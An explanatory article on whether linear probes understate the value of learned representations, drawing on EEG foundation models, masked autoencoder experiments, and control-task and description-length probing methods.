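# Does linear probing understate the value of learned representations?

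## What a linear probe measures

Linear probing is a way to evaluate a neural network after its main training. The evaluator leaves the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, passes labelled examples through the network and trains one linear classifier on the outputs. The classifier's accuracy on fresh examples is the linear probe score. Researchers use these scores to compare models of images, speech, heartbeats and brain signals, and to judge how much those models learned from data without labels. Many users, however, can do more than train a linear classifier. They may attach a nonlinear one, continue training the network, or adapt it to one patient. The dispute is over whether, and in what sense, a linear probe score understates the network's value to these users.

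### From a recording to a representation

Most of the recent evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A typical dataset is PhysioNet-MI, with recordings of 109 people who imagined moving the left fist, the right fist, both fists or both feet. The task is to identify the imagined movement from the recording. Each trial has 64 channels and lasts four seconds at 200 samples a second, which gives a table of 64 rows and 800 columns, or 51,200 numbers.

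*CBraMod* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that processes such tables. The network cuts every channel into one-second patches, which gives 64 × 4 = 256 patches of 200 samples each. A first stage converts each patch into a vector of 200 numbers, using both the waveform and its frequency content. Twelve more layers, called blocks, then mix information between patches from the same moment on different channels, and between patches from different moments on the same channel. The output is 256 vectors of 200 numbers each, called tokens. The network is called an encoder, and the full set of tokens is its representation of the trial. This representation contains 51,200 numbers, as many as the trial itself, so the encoder here rearranges the signal without compressing it.

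Wang and colleagues trained the encoder without labels. They cut more than 9,000 hours of hospital EEG into 30-second samples, hid a random half of the patches in each, and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden ones. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training target comes from the data themselves. Other self-supervised methods train an encoder to give matching outputs for different views of the same recording. An EEG foundation model is an encoder pretrained with a self-supervised method on large collections of EEG and intended for many tasks. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 55 of them. Reconstructing missing signal is a different task from telling fists from feet, so a separate test is needed to find out whether pretraining on the first prepared the encoder for the second.

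### The probe itself

Write *f* for the encoder and *x* for a trial, so that *f*(*x*) is the set of tokens. A linear classifier needs a single vector of fixed length, and the evaluator therefore chooses a readout *r*, a rule that turns the tokens into one vector. The classifier multiplies that vector by a matrix *W*, with one row per class, and adds a vector of offsets *b*. Given *n* labelled trials with labels *y*, probing means solving

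minimise over *W* and *b* only: (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ( *W r*(*f*(*x*ᵢ)) + *b*, *y*ᵢ )

where ℓ is a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Evaluators commonly add a penalty on large entries of *W* and choose its strength on separate validation data. Nothing in the procedure alters *f*.

The readout determines how many parameters the probe has. If the evaluator averages CBraMod's 256 tokens, the classifier receives 200 features and has 804 parameters to learn for four classes. If the evaluator instead lays the tokens end to end (flattening), the classifier receives 51,200 features and has 204,804 parameters to learn from roughly 6,300 trials from 70 people. Flattening preserves the layout of the tokens over electrodes and time, which averaging discards, but it makes overfitting more likely. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation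 Models* (Fu, Liu and Zhao, 2026) lists several intermediate readouts, such as averaging each channel separately or adding the standard deviation over time. It also treats the layer as a choice, since a probe can take its features from any block of the encoder.

A linear probe measures linear separability, meaning how well flat boundaries in the feature space divide the classes. This is narrower than measuring how much information the features contain. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a network's later layers can never contain more information about the input than its earlier ones, because each layer is computed from the one before. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the validation error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The pixels contained all the relevant information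 about the picture, but in a form that a linear classifier could barely use. A low probe score can therefore mean either that the encoder lost the relevant information or that it kept the information in a form that no linear boundary can exploit, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the other protocols may change

Several protocols with increasing freedom lie between a linear probe and a network trained entirely on the task. The table gives their size for CBraMod on PhysioNet-MI, with an averaging readout for those that need one.

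| Protocol | What training may change | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | *W* and *b* | 804 numbers |
| Attentive probe | *W*, *b* and the rule for weighting tokens | 1,004, with one query vector |
| Nonlinear probe | A small nonlinear network on the frozen outputs | 20,504, with 100 hidden units |
| Partial fine-tuning | The classifier and the encoder's last few blocks | A few of the 12 blocks |
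| LoRA | The classifier and small matrices added to the encoder's own | 3,200 per 200 × 200 matrix, at rank 8 |
| Full fine-tuning | The classifier and every encoder weight, from pretrained values | About 4 million |
| Training from scratch | The same weights, from random values | About 4 million |

An attentive probe replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average. In a simple version, the probe learns a query vector *q*, gives token *h*ᵢ the weight *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ), and passes the weighted sum Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ to a linear classifier. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) use a probe of this kind and train only the query and the linear layer. A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer between the features and the class scores. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares both kinds of probe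 with the averaged linear probe on the same frozen features.

Partial fine-tuning is the first protocol that alters the encoder. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a paper on image models, defines it as training the last several layers while freezing the others. With zero blocks trained, it is a linear probe, as *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) notes. With half a block trained, it amounts to a nonlinear head. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes an original weight matrix *M* and adds to it a product *BA* of two thin matrices. If *M* is 200 by 200 and the rank is 8, *B* and *A* together have 3,200 entries, while *M* has 40,000. Fu and colleagues insert such additions in all twelve blocks of CBraMod. LoRA thus changes earlier layers than partial fine-tuning does but is more limited in how it can change each matrix. Which method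 allows more change to the encoder overall depends on the settings.

Full fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. Training from scratch uses no pretrained weights, whether the model is a large encoder with random starting weights or a small specialist network such as EEGNet, which is designed for EEG.

Labels such as "frozen" need checking against what the experimenters trained. For its comparisons, *MAGE* (2026), a paper on another EEG model, froze CBraMod's encoder but kept training the patch embedding, the stage that turns raw patches into vectors. By the definitions here, that is neither a linear probe nor full fine-tuning.

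The probing gap is the fine-tuned score minus the linear probe score on the same task and data split. It is usually positive, but Liu and colleagues found that some encoders, including EEGPT, did better when only the classifier was trained. A positive gap can have several causes at once. Fine-tuning may exploit pretrained features that a linear boundary cannot, compensate for a poor readout, or learn from the labels what pretraining did not provide. The size of the gap does not show how much each cause contributes.

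### How the linear probe became standard

Researchers were using linear probes before they had that name. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) calls the method the common "linear evaluation" protocol and cites users back to 2014. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), an influential early example, describes a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. To test whether this had taught the network anything about objects, the researchers froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its internal layers, pooling the features to fewer than 10,000. They ran the same test on randomly initialised networks and on one trained on object labels, and also reported fine-tuning results on other tasks. Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" later that year, comparing probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing the thing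 measured. In 2019, *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* copied an earlier linear-classifier set-up exactly to make its figures comparable, and Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, in *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, called linear probes the standard approach.

Researchers adopted linear probing partly because it takes little compute, since the encoder does not need retraining. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2023), on a model for radio astronomy, describes linear evaluation as needing little enough compute to run during pretraining as a progress check. *Exploring Visual Engagement Signals for Representation Learning* (2021) adds that frozen features suit applications with little computing power or few labels. Another reason was repeatability. Fitting a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so training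 cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution, as it can when all the weights of a deep network are trained. In practice this advantage is smaller than the theory suggests. *Automatic Shortcut Removal* reports that accuracy improved in some cases when the classifier was given two copies of the same features, even though the second copy added no information.

The main argument for linear probing, as Asano and colleagues put it, was that a linear classifier has little power of its own, so a good score must come from the representation. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, state more generally that pretraining has succeeded if simple, easily learned functions can solve new tasks on top of the encoder. Those functions need not be linear, and using linear ones is a convention. A representation that scores well also does not necessarily owe its score to pretraining. Alain and Bengio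 probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The random-initialisation control therefore puts the same architecture with untrained weights through the same procedure. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues subtract its score from the pretrained encoder's and count only the difference as the contribution of pretraining.

### Whose data trains the classifier

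With brain signals, how the evaluator divides people between the training and test sets can matter as much as the protocol. In a cross-subject test, the people in the test set contribute no data to the labelled training set. On PhysioNet-MI, Wang and colleagues train on people 1 to 70, choose settings on 71 to 89 and test on 90 to 109. The strictest version is leave-one-subject-out, where the evaluator trains on everyone but one person, tests on that person, and repeats this for each person.

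A within-subject few-shot test trains the model on a small labelled sample from one person and tests it on the rest of that person's data. For imagined movement, Liu and colleagues train on 30% of one session, which is fewer than 30 trials per class. Across their benchmark, the few-shot training sets are typically between a twentieth and a hundredth the size of the leave-one-subject-out ones. The few-shot test imitates subject-specific calibration, a short session in which a new user of a brain-computer interface (a device controlled by brain signals) provides examples for the machine to adjust to. Calibration takes effort from the user but doesn't require other people's recordings from the same device and task. The test isn't possible for some tasks. In TUAB, a collection of hospital recordings, each patient has a single label, normal or abnormal, so a model can't be calibrated on some of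 a patient's data and tested on the rest.

Other splits fall between these. For SEED-V, an emotion dataset, Wang and colleagues divide the fifteen trials of each session equally among training, validation and test. The same 16 people therefore appear in all three sets, so a good score is no evidence of how well the method works on new people.

The choice matters because people's signals differ so much. Saha and Baumert (2020), in *Intra- and Inter-subject Variability in EEG-Based Sensorimotor Brain Computer Interface*, review the reasons: the folding and thickness of the cortex, mental strategy, and passing states such as fatigue and attention. Liu and colleagues add electrode placement, electrical contact with the skin and noise in the room. The same person's signals also vary from session to session, although *EEGs Vary Less Between Lab and Home Locations* reports that signals differ less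 between those locations than between people. Peksa (2026), in *Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, notes that two datasets with similar hardware and nominally the same task can still differ because of training, session length or feedback.

One form of the problem is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes between training and test while the relation between input and label may stay the same. A cross-subject linear probe is exposed to it because it applies the same *W* and *b* to everybody. If a new person's features lie elsewhere in the space, the boundary is in the wrong place for that person. The effect can be large. Saha and Baumert cite person-to-person transfer accuracies of 90% for one pair and 63% for another. *Wavelet Entropy-Based Inter-subject Associative Cortical Source Localization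 for Sensorimotor BCI* gives this as the reason most brain-computer interfaces still require a training session for each user.

### Three senses of "understates"

Suppose encoder A scores 40% with a linear probe and 60% after fine-tuning, encoder B scores 45% and 55%, and a small network trained from scratch scores 50%. These figures illustrate three different complaints about linear probing.

In the absolute sense, a probe understates an encoder if its score is lower than the encoder reaches after adaptation, by 20 points for A and 10 for B. In the baseline sense, it makes an encoder look worse than a competitor that the encoder would beat once adapted. Both A and B lose to the small network while frozen and overtake it after fine-tuning. In the ranking sense, the probe puts encoders in the wrong order, here B ahead of A. If every encoder gained the same 15 points from fine-tuning, probe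 scores would be too low but the ranking would still be correct. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) reports both absolute and ranking problems for image models, with linear evaluation giving lower scores than fine-tuning and sometimes different conclusions about which model is better.

A low probe score can accurately reflect a representation's value. Saha and Baumert estimate that 15–30% of people cannot produce a brain pattern clear enough to control an interface, and changing the classifier will not help if the signal is missing. The probe score is also the right estimate of value for someone who will only fit a linear classifier with the same readout, however much fine-tuning might have improved the result.

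Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* argues that linear probes understate representations because they miss strong but nonlinear features. Others consider the frozen probe the fairer test because, as Maye-Lasserre and colleagues argue, once labels update the encoder, nobody can separate what it learned in pretraining from what it learned from the labels. A third view attributes much of the gap to badly built probes. Fu and colleagues hold that a probe on the averaged final layer can score far below what a better readout recovers from the same frozen tokens.

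## The case that linear probes understate representations

An encoder can keep relevant information in a form that no linear classifier can exploit. Training a small nonlinear network on the same features, or retraining the encoder's last few blocks, may recover most of that information. The linear probe score therefore underestimates how useful the encoder is to someone who uses either method.

### A rhythm with random phase

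Brain rhythms supply a case simple enough to work through. When a person imagines moving a hand, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second over the motor cortex weakens. The label depends on the rhythm's strength. It does not depend on the phase, the point in the cycle at which the trial happens to begin. Write the signal as

*x*(*t*) = *A* sin(*ωt* + *φ*)

where the amplitude *A* differs between the classes and every phase *φ* is equally likely. A linear readout multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Since all the terms have the same frequency, the sum simplifies to

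Σₜ *w*(*t*) *x*(*t*) = *A R* sin(*φ* + *ψ*)

where *R* and *ψ* depend only on the weights. Over all phases this averages to zero, whatever the weights and whatever the amplitude, so both classes have the same average score. With enough trials, cross-entropy training then leaves every weight at zero. The slope of the loss at that point depends only on the average signal of each class, both averages are zero, and in a convex problem a point with no slope is the minimum. The trained probe performs at chance. (A threshold set by hand could do somewhat better, because only the strong rhythm ever produces the largest values, but training would not find it.)

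Squaring the samples first changes the outcome:

*x*(*t*)² = *A*²/2 − (*A*²/2) cos(2*ωt* + 2*φ*)

The cosine averages to zero over a whole number of cycles, which leaves *A*²/2. If the two classes have amplitudes of 4 and 2, their mean squares are 8 and 2, so a threshold of 5 classifies every trial correctly.

The same thing can happen one stage later, in an encoder's output. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, *a* = *A* cos *φ* and *b* = *A* sin *φ*. The trials then lie on two concentric circles, one for each class. No straight line separates the circles, and a linear probe scores at chance. But the output fully preserves the amplitude. The sum *a*² + *b*² = *A*² identifies the class exactly, and a nonlinear probe with a modest hidden layer can learn to approximate this rule closely.

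The algebra proves that such a gap is possible, but not how often it occurs. Encoders also apply many nonlinear steps, and if one output *A*² directly, a linear probe could use it. Experiments are needed to show whether real encoders leave useful information in a form that a linear probe can't use, and the best-known experiment used photographs.

### The masked autoencoder experiment

The argument in its current form comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, which Kaiming He and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2022. They trained ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 blocks and about 300 million weights, on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They cut each photograph into patches, hid 75% of them and passed only the visible ones through the encoder. A much smaller network, the decoder, then predicted the missing pixels. After pretraining,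 they discarded the decoder and tested the masked autoencoder (MAE) by retraining different numbers of its last blocks on the class labels.

For comparison, the same tests were run on MoCo v3, which learns by matching different views of an image, an approach called joint embedding. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Blocks retrained | MAE | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5 | 77.6 |
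| Half of the last block | 79.1 | not reported |
| 1 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| 12 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| 24 (full fine-tuning) | 84.9 | 84.1 |

MAE has a probing gap of 11.4 points, and retraining half of one block closes about half of it. All three kinds of understatement appear in these figures. Under the linear probe, MAE and MoCo v3 both score well below their fine-tuned accuracy. They also score below the same network trained from scratch, which reached 82.5%, although both beat it after full fine-tuning. The ranking changes too. MoCo v3 leads MAE by 4.1 points under the linear probe but trails it by 1.1 when one block is retrained. MAE's lead peaks at 2.6 points with four blocks retrained and shrinks to 0.8 with full fine-tuning.

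He and colleagues concluded that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger as nonlinear features. Object detection results were consistent with this. After fine-tuning on COCO, a ViT-L pretrained with MAE reached an average precision of 53.3, compared with 49.3 for one pretrained with MoCo v3. Someone choosing between the two by linear probe would have picked MoCo v3, the model that scored four points lower on detection.

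Linear probe scores can also mislead researchers choosing between designs of a single method, because large differences in probe score can nearly disappear after fine-tuning. Cutting MAE's decoder from eight blocks to one lowered its linear probe score from 73.5% to 65.5%, but its fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Hiding 40% of the patches rather than 75% lowered the probe score by 6.5 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.2. Predicting coded image tokens instead of raw pixels lowered the probe score by 1.9 points but raised fine-tuned accuracy by 0.4.

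### Why the last layers suit a linear probe badly

He and colleagues suggested an explanation for the decoder result. Predicting pixels requires fine detail about colour and texture, which is of little use for naming the object. Some layers near the end of the system have to convert general features into that detail. If the decoder is too small to do this, the encoder's last blocks do it, and a probe on the final layer receives features specialised for reconstruction. A deeper decoder takes over the conversion. Fine-tuning makes the decoder's depth almost irrelevant because it can adapt the encoder's last blocks to the new task.

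Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on larger models in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. They evaluated each block's features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the images closest to it and requires no training. In an MAE with 32 blocks, accuracy was 55.0% at the last block and 62.1% at block 24. For labelling every pixel of a scene, the best features came from block 20. When they trained a similar encoder with a 32-block decoder instead of an 8-block one, nearest-neighbour accuracy at the output rose from 35.3% to 55.8%. But accuracy fell to 32.0% with a decoder that was both wide and very deep, which they attribute to the decoder taking over work that the encoder should have learned to do.

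Yang and colleagues also repeated the partial fine-tuning test with current models. Under the linear probe, their improved MAE, Pixio, trailed DINOv3, a leading encoder that combines joint embedding with masked prediction. Retraining the last block narrowed the gap substantially but, unlike in 2021, did not reverse the ranking. The comparison favours DINOv3 on this benchmark because its pretraining data included the ImageNet photographs many times over, while Pixio's did not deliberately include any.

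*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) examines how fine-tuning changes a model's features. It compares layers of ViT-B, a 12-block model, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two layers match in which images they place near one another. Two joint-embedding encoders, MoCo v3 and DINO, had very similar layers, while MAE's layers were unlike either. After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, MAE closely resembled a MoCo v3 model trained without labels. The largest changes were in the attention layers, which determine how information moves between image patches.

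Shekhar and colleagues' probes show that fine-tuning moved class information into MAE's last layer. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on all the layers together scored 2.4 points higher than one on the last layer alone. After fine-tuning, the earlier layers added nothing. Fine-tuning also removed information about which way objects face. When the researchers trained an image generator to rebuild photographs from MAE's original features, the objects always faced the same way as in the photograph. With features from the fine-tuned model, they faced either way, as they did with the joint-embedding encoders. Ignoring left and right helps in naming objects, but the fine-tuned score then belongs to a different representation from the one the linear probe tested, because training on the labels removed some of its content.

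More recent work finds other leftovers of the pretraining task in the final layers. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, compared encoders' responses to real photographs and to synthetic noise. Every encoder pretrained with masking, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, had strong components that encoded a patch's position regardless of the image's content, while the purely joint-embedding DINO did not. In most of the masked models these components grew again in the last layers, and in MAE they were strong throughout.

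This supports the general idea that last layers are specialised but explains little of the probing gap. Removing the positional components raised MAE's nearest-neighbour accuracy by 1.3 points and DINOv3's by 0.01. The removal is a linear operation, so a trained linear probe can learn to ignore those components, which is why Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues avoided trained classifiers in their tests.

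### Reconstruction and joint embedding compared

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for why the two kinds of pretraining produce such different features. They solve both exactly for linear encoders, on data that mix useful components with irrelevant ones. To illustrate the result, suppose each example consists of a number *s*, which determines the label and has variance 1, and a number *n*, which is irrelevant and has variance *σ*². The encoder can keep only one number. Each training view leaves *s* unchanged and adds fresh noise of variance *α*²*σ*² to *n*.

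An encoder trained to reconstruct the original pair keeps whichever number removes more of the error. Keeping the useful number, *s*, removes 1. Keeping the irrelevant number, *n*, which the encoder receives only in its noisy version, removes *σ*²/(1 + *α*²). The encoder therefore keeps *n* whenever *σ*² is greater than 1 + *α*². If *σ*² is 10, for example, it keeps *s* only when *α* exceeds 3. A joint-embedding encoder has to make its outputs for two views match while keeping their overall variance fixed, so it keeps the number that is more correlated between views. That correlation is 1 for *s* and 1/(1 + *α*²) for *n*, so the encoder keeps *s* for any *α* above zero, however large *σ* is. This agrees with the finding of Van Assel and colleagues that joint embedding is preferable when the irrelevant part of the signal is strong, and that reconstruction is preferable when it is weak, because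 reconstruction depends less on well-chosen alterations of the data.

The model also shows that a large gain from fine-tuning does not prove that the probe understated the representation. If the encoder has kept *n*, then *s* is gone and no classifier on top can recover it. The representation holds nothing of value for the task, so the low probe score is correct. Full fine-tuning would still do well, because the encoder would learn from the labels to output *s*. In the same setting, Van Assel and colleagues prove that a model trained with labels finds the useful components given enough examples, whatever the alterations. Real encoders have room for far more than one number (1,024 per token in ViT-L), so they rarely lose all the useful information.

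Which features count as irrelevant depends on the task, and on other tasks reconstruction often does better under linear probing. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, ran linear probes on 19 classification tasks. MAE averaged 54.3% on ordinary photographs, against 67.1% for MoCo v3, but led by 42.2% to 37.7% on tasks about counting, orientation and distance. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), methods that match views typically discard the cues such tasks require. Shekhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in object detection with frozen encoders, where MAE scored 30.3 and MoCo v3 28.8, with MAE's advantage coming from small objects.

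Linear heads can also underrate encoders that are not trained by reconstruction, such as DINOv3. Yang and colleagues estimated distances in driving scenes from frozen features. With a linear head, the average error was 4.42 metres for the original MAE and 4.94 for DINOv3. With a larger nonlinear head that also used earlier layers, DINOv3 did better, with an error of 2.39 metres against MAE's 2.74. The understatement arises wherever an encoder's final layer does not represent the relevant quantity linearly, which depends on both the encoder and the task.

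### Better access or new learning

Retraining a block gives better access to what the encoder contains, but it also adds many trainable weights. The linear classifier in the MAE experiment has about 1 million weights. Retraining half of a ViT-L block adds 8.4 million and a whole block adds 12.6 million, all fitted to 1.3 million labelled images. A network that size can learn new features as well as use existing ones, so the jump from 73.5% to 81.0% does not by itself show that the encoder already held the features behind the extra 7.5 points in usable form.

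The training recipe also changed. He et al. trained the linear probe with plain cropped images. For partial fine-tuning, they distorted and blended the images, used a different optimiser, and chose the best of three training lengths for each number of blocks. They used different recipes because they found that such measures generally harm a linear probe. Each recipe suited its protocol, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the nonlinear layers from that of the extra image variety those layers could make use of.

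MoCo v3 is a partial control because it received the same additional capacity. Retraining one block raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 7.5 for MAE. MAE also finished higher, so its larger gain wasn't just a result of having more room to improve. When only block 24 is retrained, the first 23 blocks remain uninfluenced by labels, so the retraining is equivalent to fitting a large nonlinear probe to the output of block 23. That output must have been more useful to such a probe in MAE than in MoCo v3. This is the experiment's best evidence that linear probes understate representations, and it applies only to the first few blocks retrained. The further rise from 81.0% to 84.9% comes from changing the lower layers too, so it shows that the pretrained weights are a good starting point, not that the frozen representation is good.

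A stricter test keeps the whole encoder frozen and replaces only the linear classifier. Shekhar and colleagues did this for ViT-B, training nonlinear probes of increasing depth on the final class token, the vector that summarises the image. The best probe, with three layers, raised MAE's accuracy by 1.33 points from 67.7%, while MoCo v3 and DINO gained less than half a point each. MAE's larger gain would be expected if linear probes understate its representations more, but it is disappointingly small. It left MAE about seven points below the 76.3% that MoCo v3 scored with a linear probe.

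Retraining half a block added 5.6 points in one experiment, while a frozen nonlinear probe added 1.3 in the other. The gap might be explained by differences in encoder size and in the image variety of the recipes. The half block also started from pretrained weights and took its input from before the encoder's last, reconstruction-oriented step. Neither experiment isolates these factors. Much of the information may also have been in the patch tokens rather than the class token, since Lowe and colleagues gained 8.8 points with an attentive probe on a frozen MAE of the same size. If so, much of what looks like nonlinearity comes from how the probe combines the tokens.

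The word "usable" is also too broad, because a network trained from scratch can learn to use even raw pixels, which nobody would call a good representation. A good representation requires little further learning. Accuracy after retraining on 1.3 million labels is a weak test of this, because so many labels can largely compensate for a poor representation. Accuracy after retraining on a limited number of labels is a better test.

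Lowe and colleagues did so while comparing MAE with their own method, Bootleg. Bootleg predicts the activity of several hidden layers in a slowly updated copy of the encoder, rather than pixels. Their small training set had 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 images per class. The table gives Bootleg's lead over MAE in percentage points.

| Encoder size | Linear probe, all labels | Full fine-tuning, all labels | Full fine-tuning, 1% of labels |
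|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 20.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B | 9.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L | 3.6 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

With all the labels, fine-tuning erases most of MAE's deficit, as expected from the 2021 results. With 1% of the labels, the deficit is larger than it was under the linear probe. At ViT-B size, MAE reached 55.9% and Bootleg 70.5%, and LoRA gave nearly the same result. If MAE's features had needed only a flexible classifier, a few labels should have been enough to recover much of their value. Apparently the model has to learn to adapt its features from reconstruction to recognition, and 1% of the labels is too few for that.

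Lowe and colleagues suggest that the differences after full fine-tuning are also small because the recipe is strong and earlier researchers had optimised it for MAE. If so, the middle column underestimates Bootleg's advantage. Either way, Bootleg leads in all nine comparisons, so an encoder can do well after fine-tuning without giving up linear separability.

A linear probe therefore understates an encoder like MAE most clearly for users with many labels. Users of brain recordings often have far fewer. In the within-subject tests described earlier, a model gets fewer than 30 labelled trials per class. That is far closer to the 1% condition than to full ImageNet, although results from photographs may not carry over to EEG.

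## The case that the frozen linear probe is the fairer test

The more freedom an evaluator gives the classifier, the more the score depends on the classifier and its labels instead of the encoder. An extreme case makes the problem plain. Suppose an encoder *f* loses no information, so that some function *f*⁻¹ recovers the input from the output, and suppose the probe can learn any function at all. Let *g* be the best possible classifier of raw inputs. The probe can then learn

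*h*(*z*) = *g*(*f*⁻¹(*z*))

which gives *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*. Every lossless encoder therefore reaches the same best score, and so does the raw input with no encoder. The case is not far-fetched, since CBraMod outputs as many numbers as it takes in and could in principle be lossless.

A linear probe is far from this extreme. Whether a probe needs to be that simple depends on how much of the task a more flexible probe learns by itself, and researchers studying language models have devised several ways to measure this.

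### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. They then invented a control task. For every word *v* in the vocabulary they drew a random tag *C*(*v*) and made it the correct answer wherever that word occurred, so that a sentence *x*₁, …, *x*_T has the labels

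*C*(*x*₁), *C*(*x*₂), …, *C*(*x*_T)

These labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
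| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

On a second task, finding which other word each word depends on, the choice of probe mattered more. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. The extra 4.9 points may come from nonlinear structure in ELMo's vectors or from the probe's own learning. The low selectivity shows that the probe could memorise, but not that it did.

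Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe. Hewitt and Liang found the linear probe slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper conflict: a new kind of probe was the least selective by this measure but the most selective by the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

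Despite these objections, control tasks remain a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as such. They are harder to use outside language because they require inputs, such as words, that recur between training and test. No two EEG trials, for example, are identical.

### Counting the effort

A different approach works with the real labels alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of communication. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe *p*, the message would cost

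−Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss. But Bob does not have the probe, so the full cost must include conveying it. A representation scores well if a good probe for it is also cheap to convey.

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe itself. She sends a first block of *t*₁ labels with no model, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

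*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 trials with four classes, and the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits. With encoder A, the next two blocks take 0.6 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 200 + 240 + 200 = 640 bits. With encoder B, they take 1.6 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 1,040 bits. The last probe is equally good with both encoders, but encoder B needs more labels to get there, which shows in the description length but not in the final score.

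The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

*L* = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ]

Here *α* is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and *β* is the distribution after training. The first term, the divergence between the two, measures how much information it takes to describe the probe. Training to minimise *L* removes units that increase this term by more than they reduce the rest of *L*. Probes on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ended with 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for the control task.

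The two codes largely agreed, and they distinguished cases that accuracy could not. On ELMo's embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, a nonlinear probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and description length never did. Voita and Titov also replaced the weights above the embedding layer with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

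All these results support penalizing a probe for its complexity and the number of labels it needs, but they do not support requiring it to be linear, since every probe in the comparison had nonlinear layers. A simple nonlinear rule can incur a much smaller total penalty than a linear rule that barely works.

### Usable information

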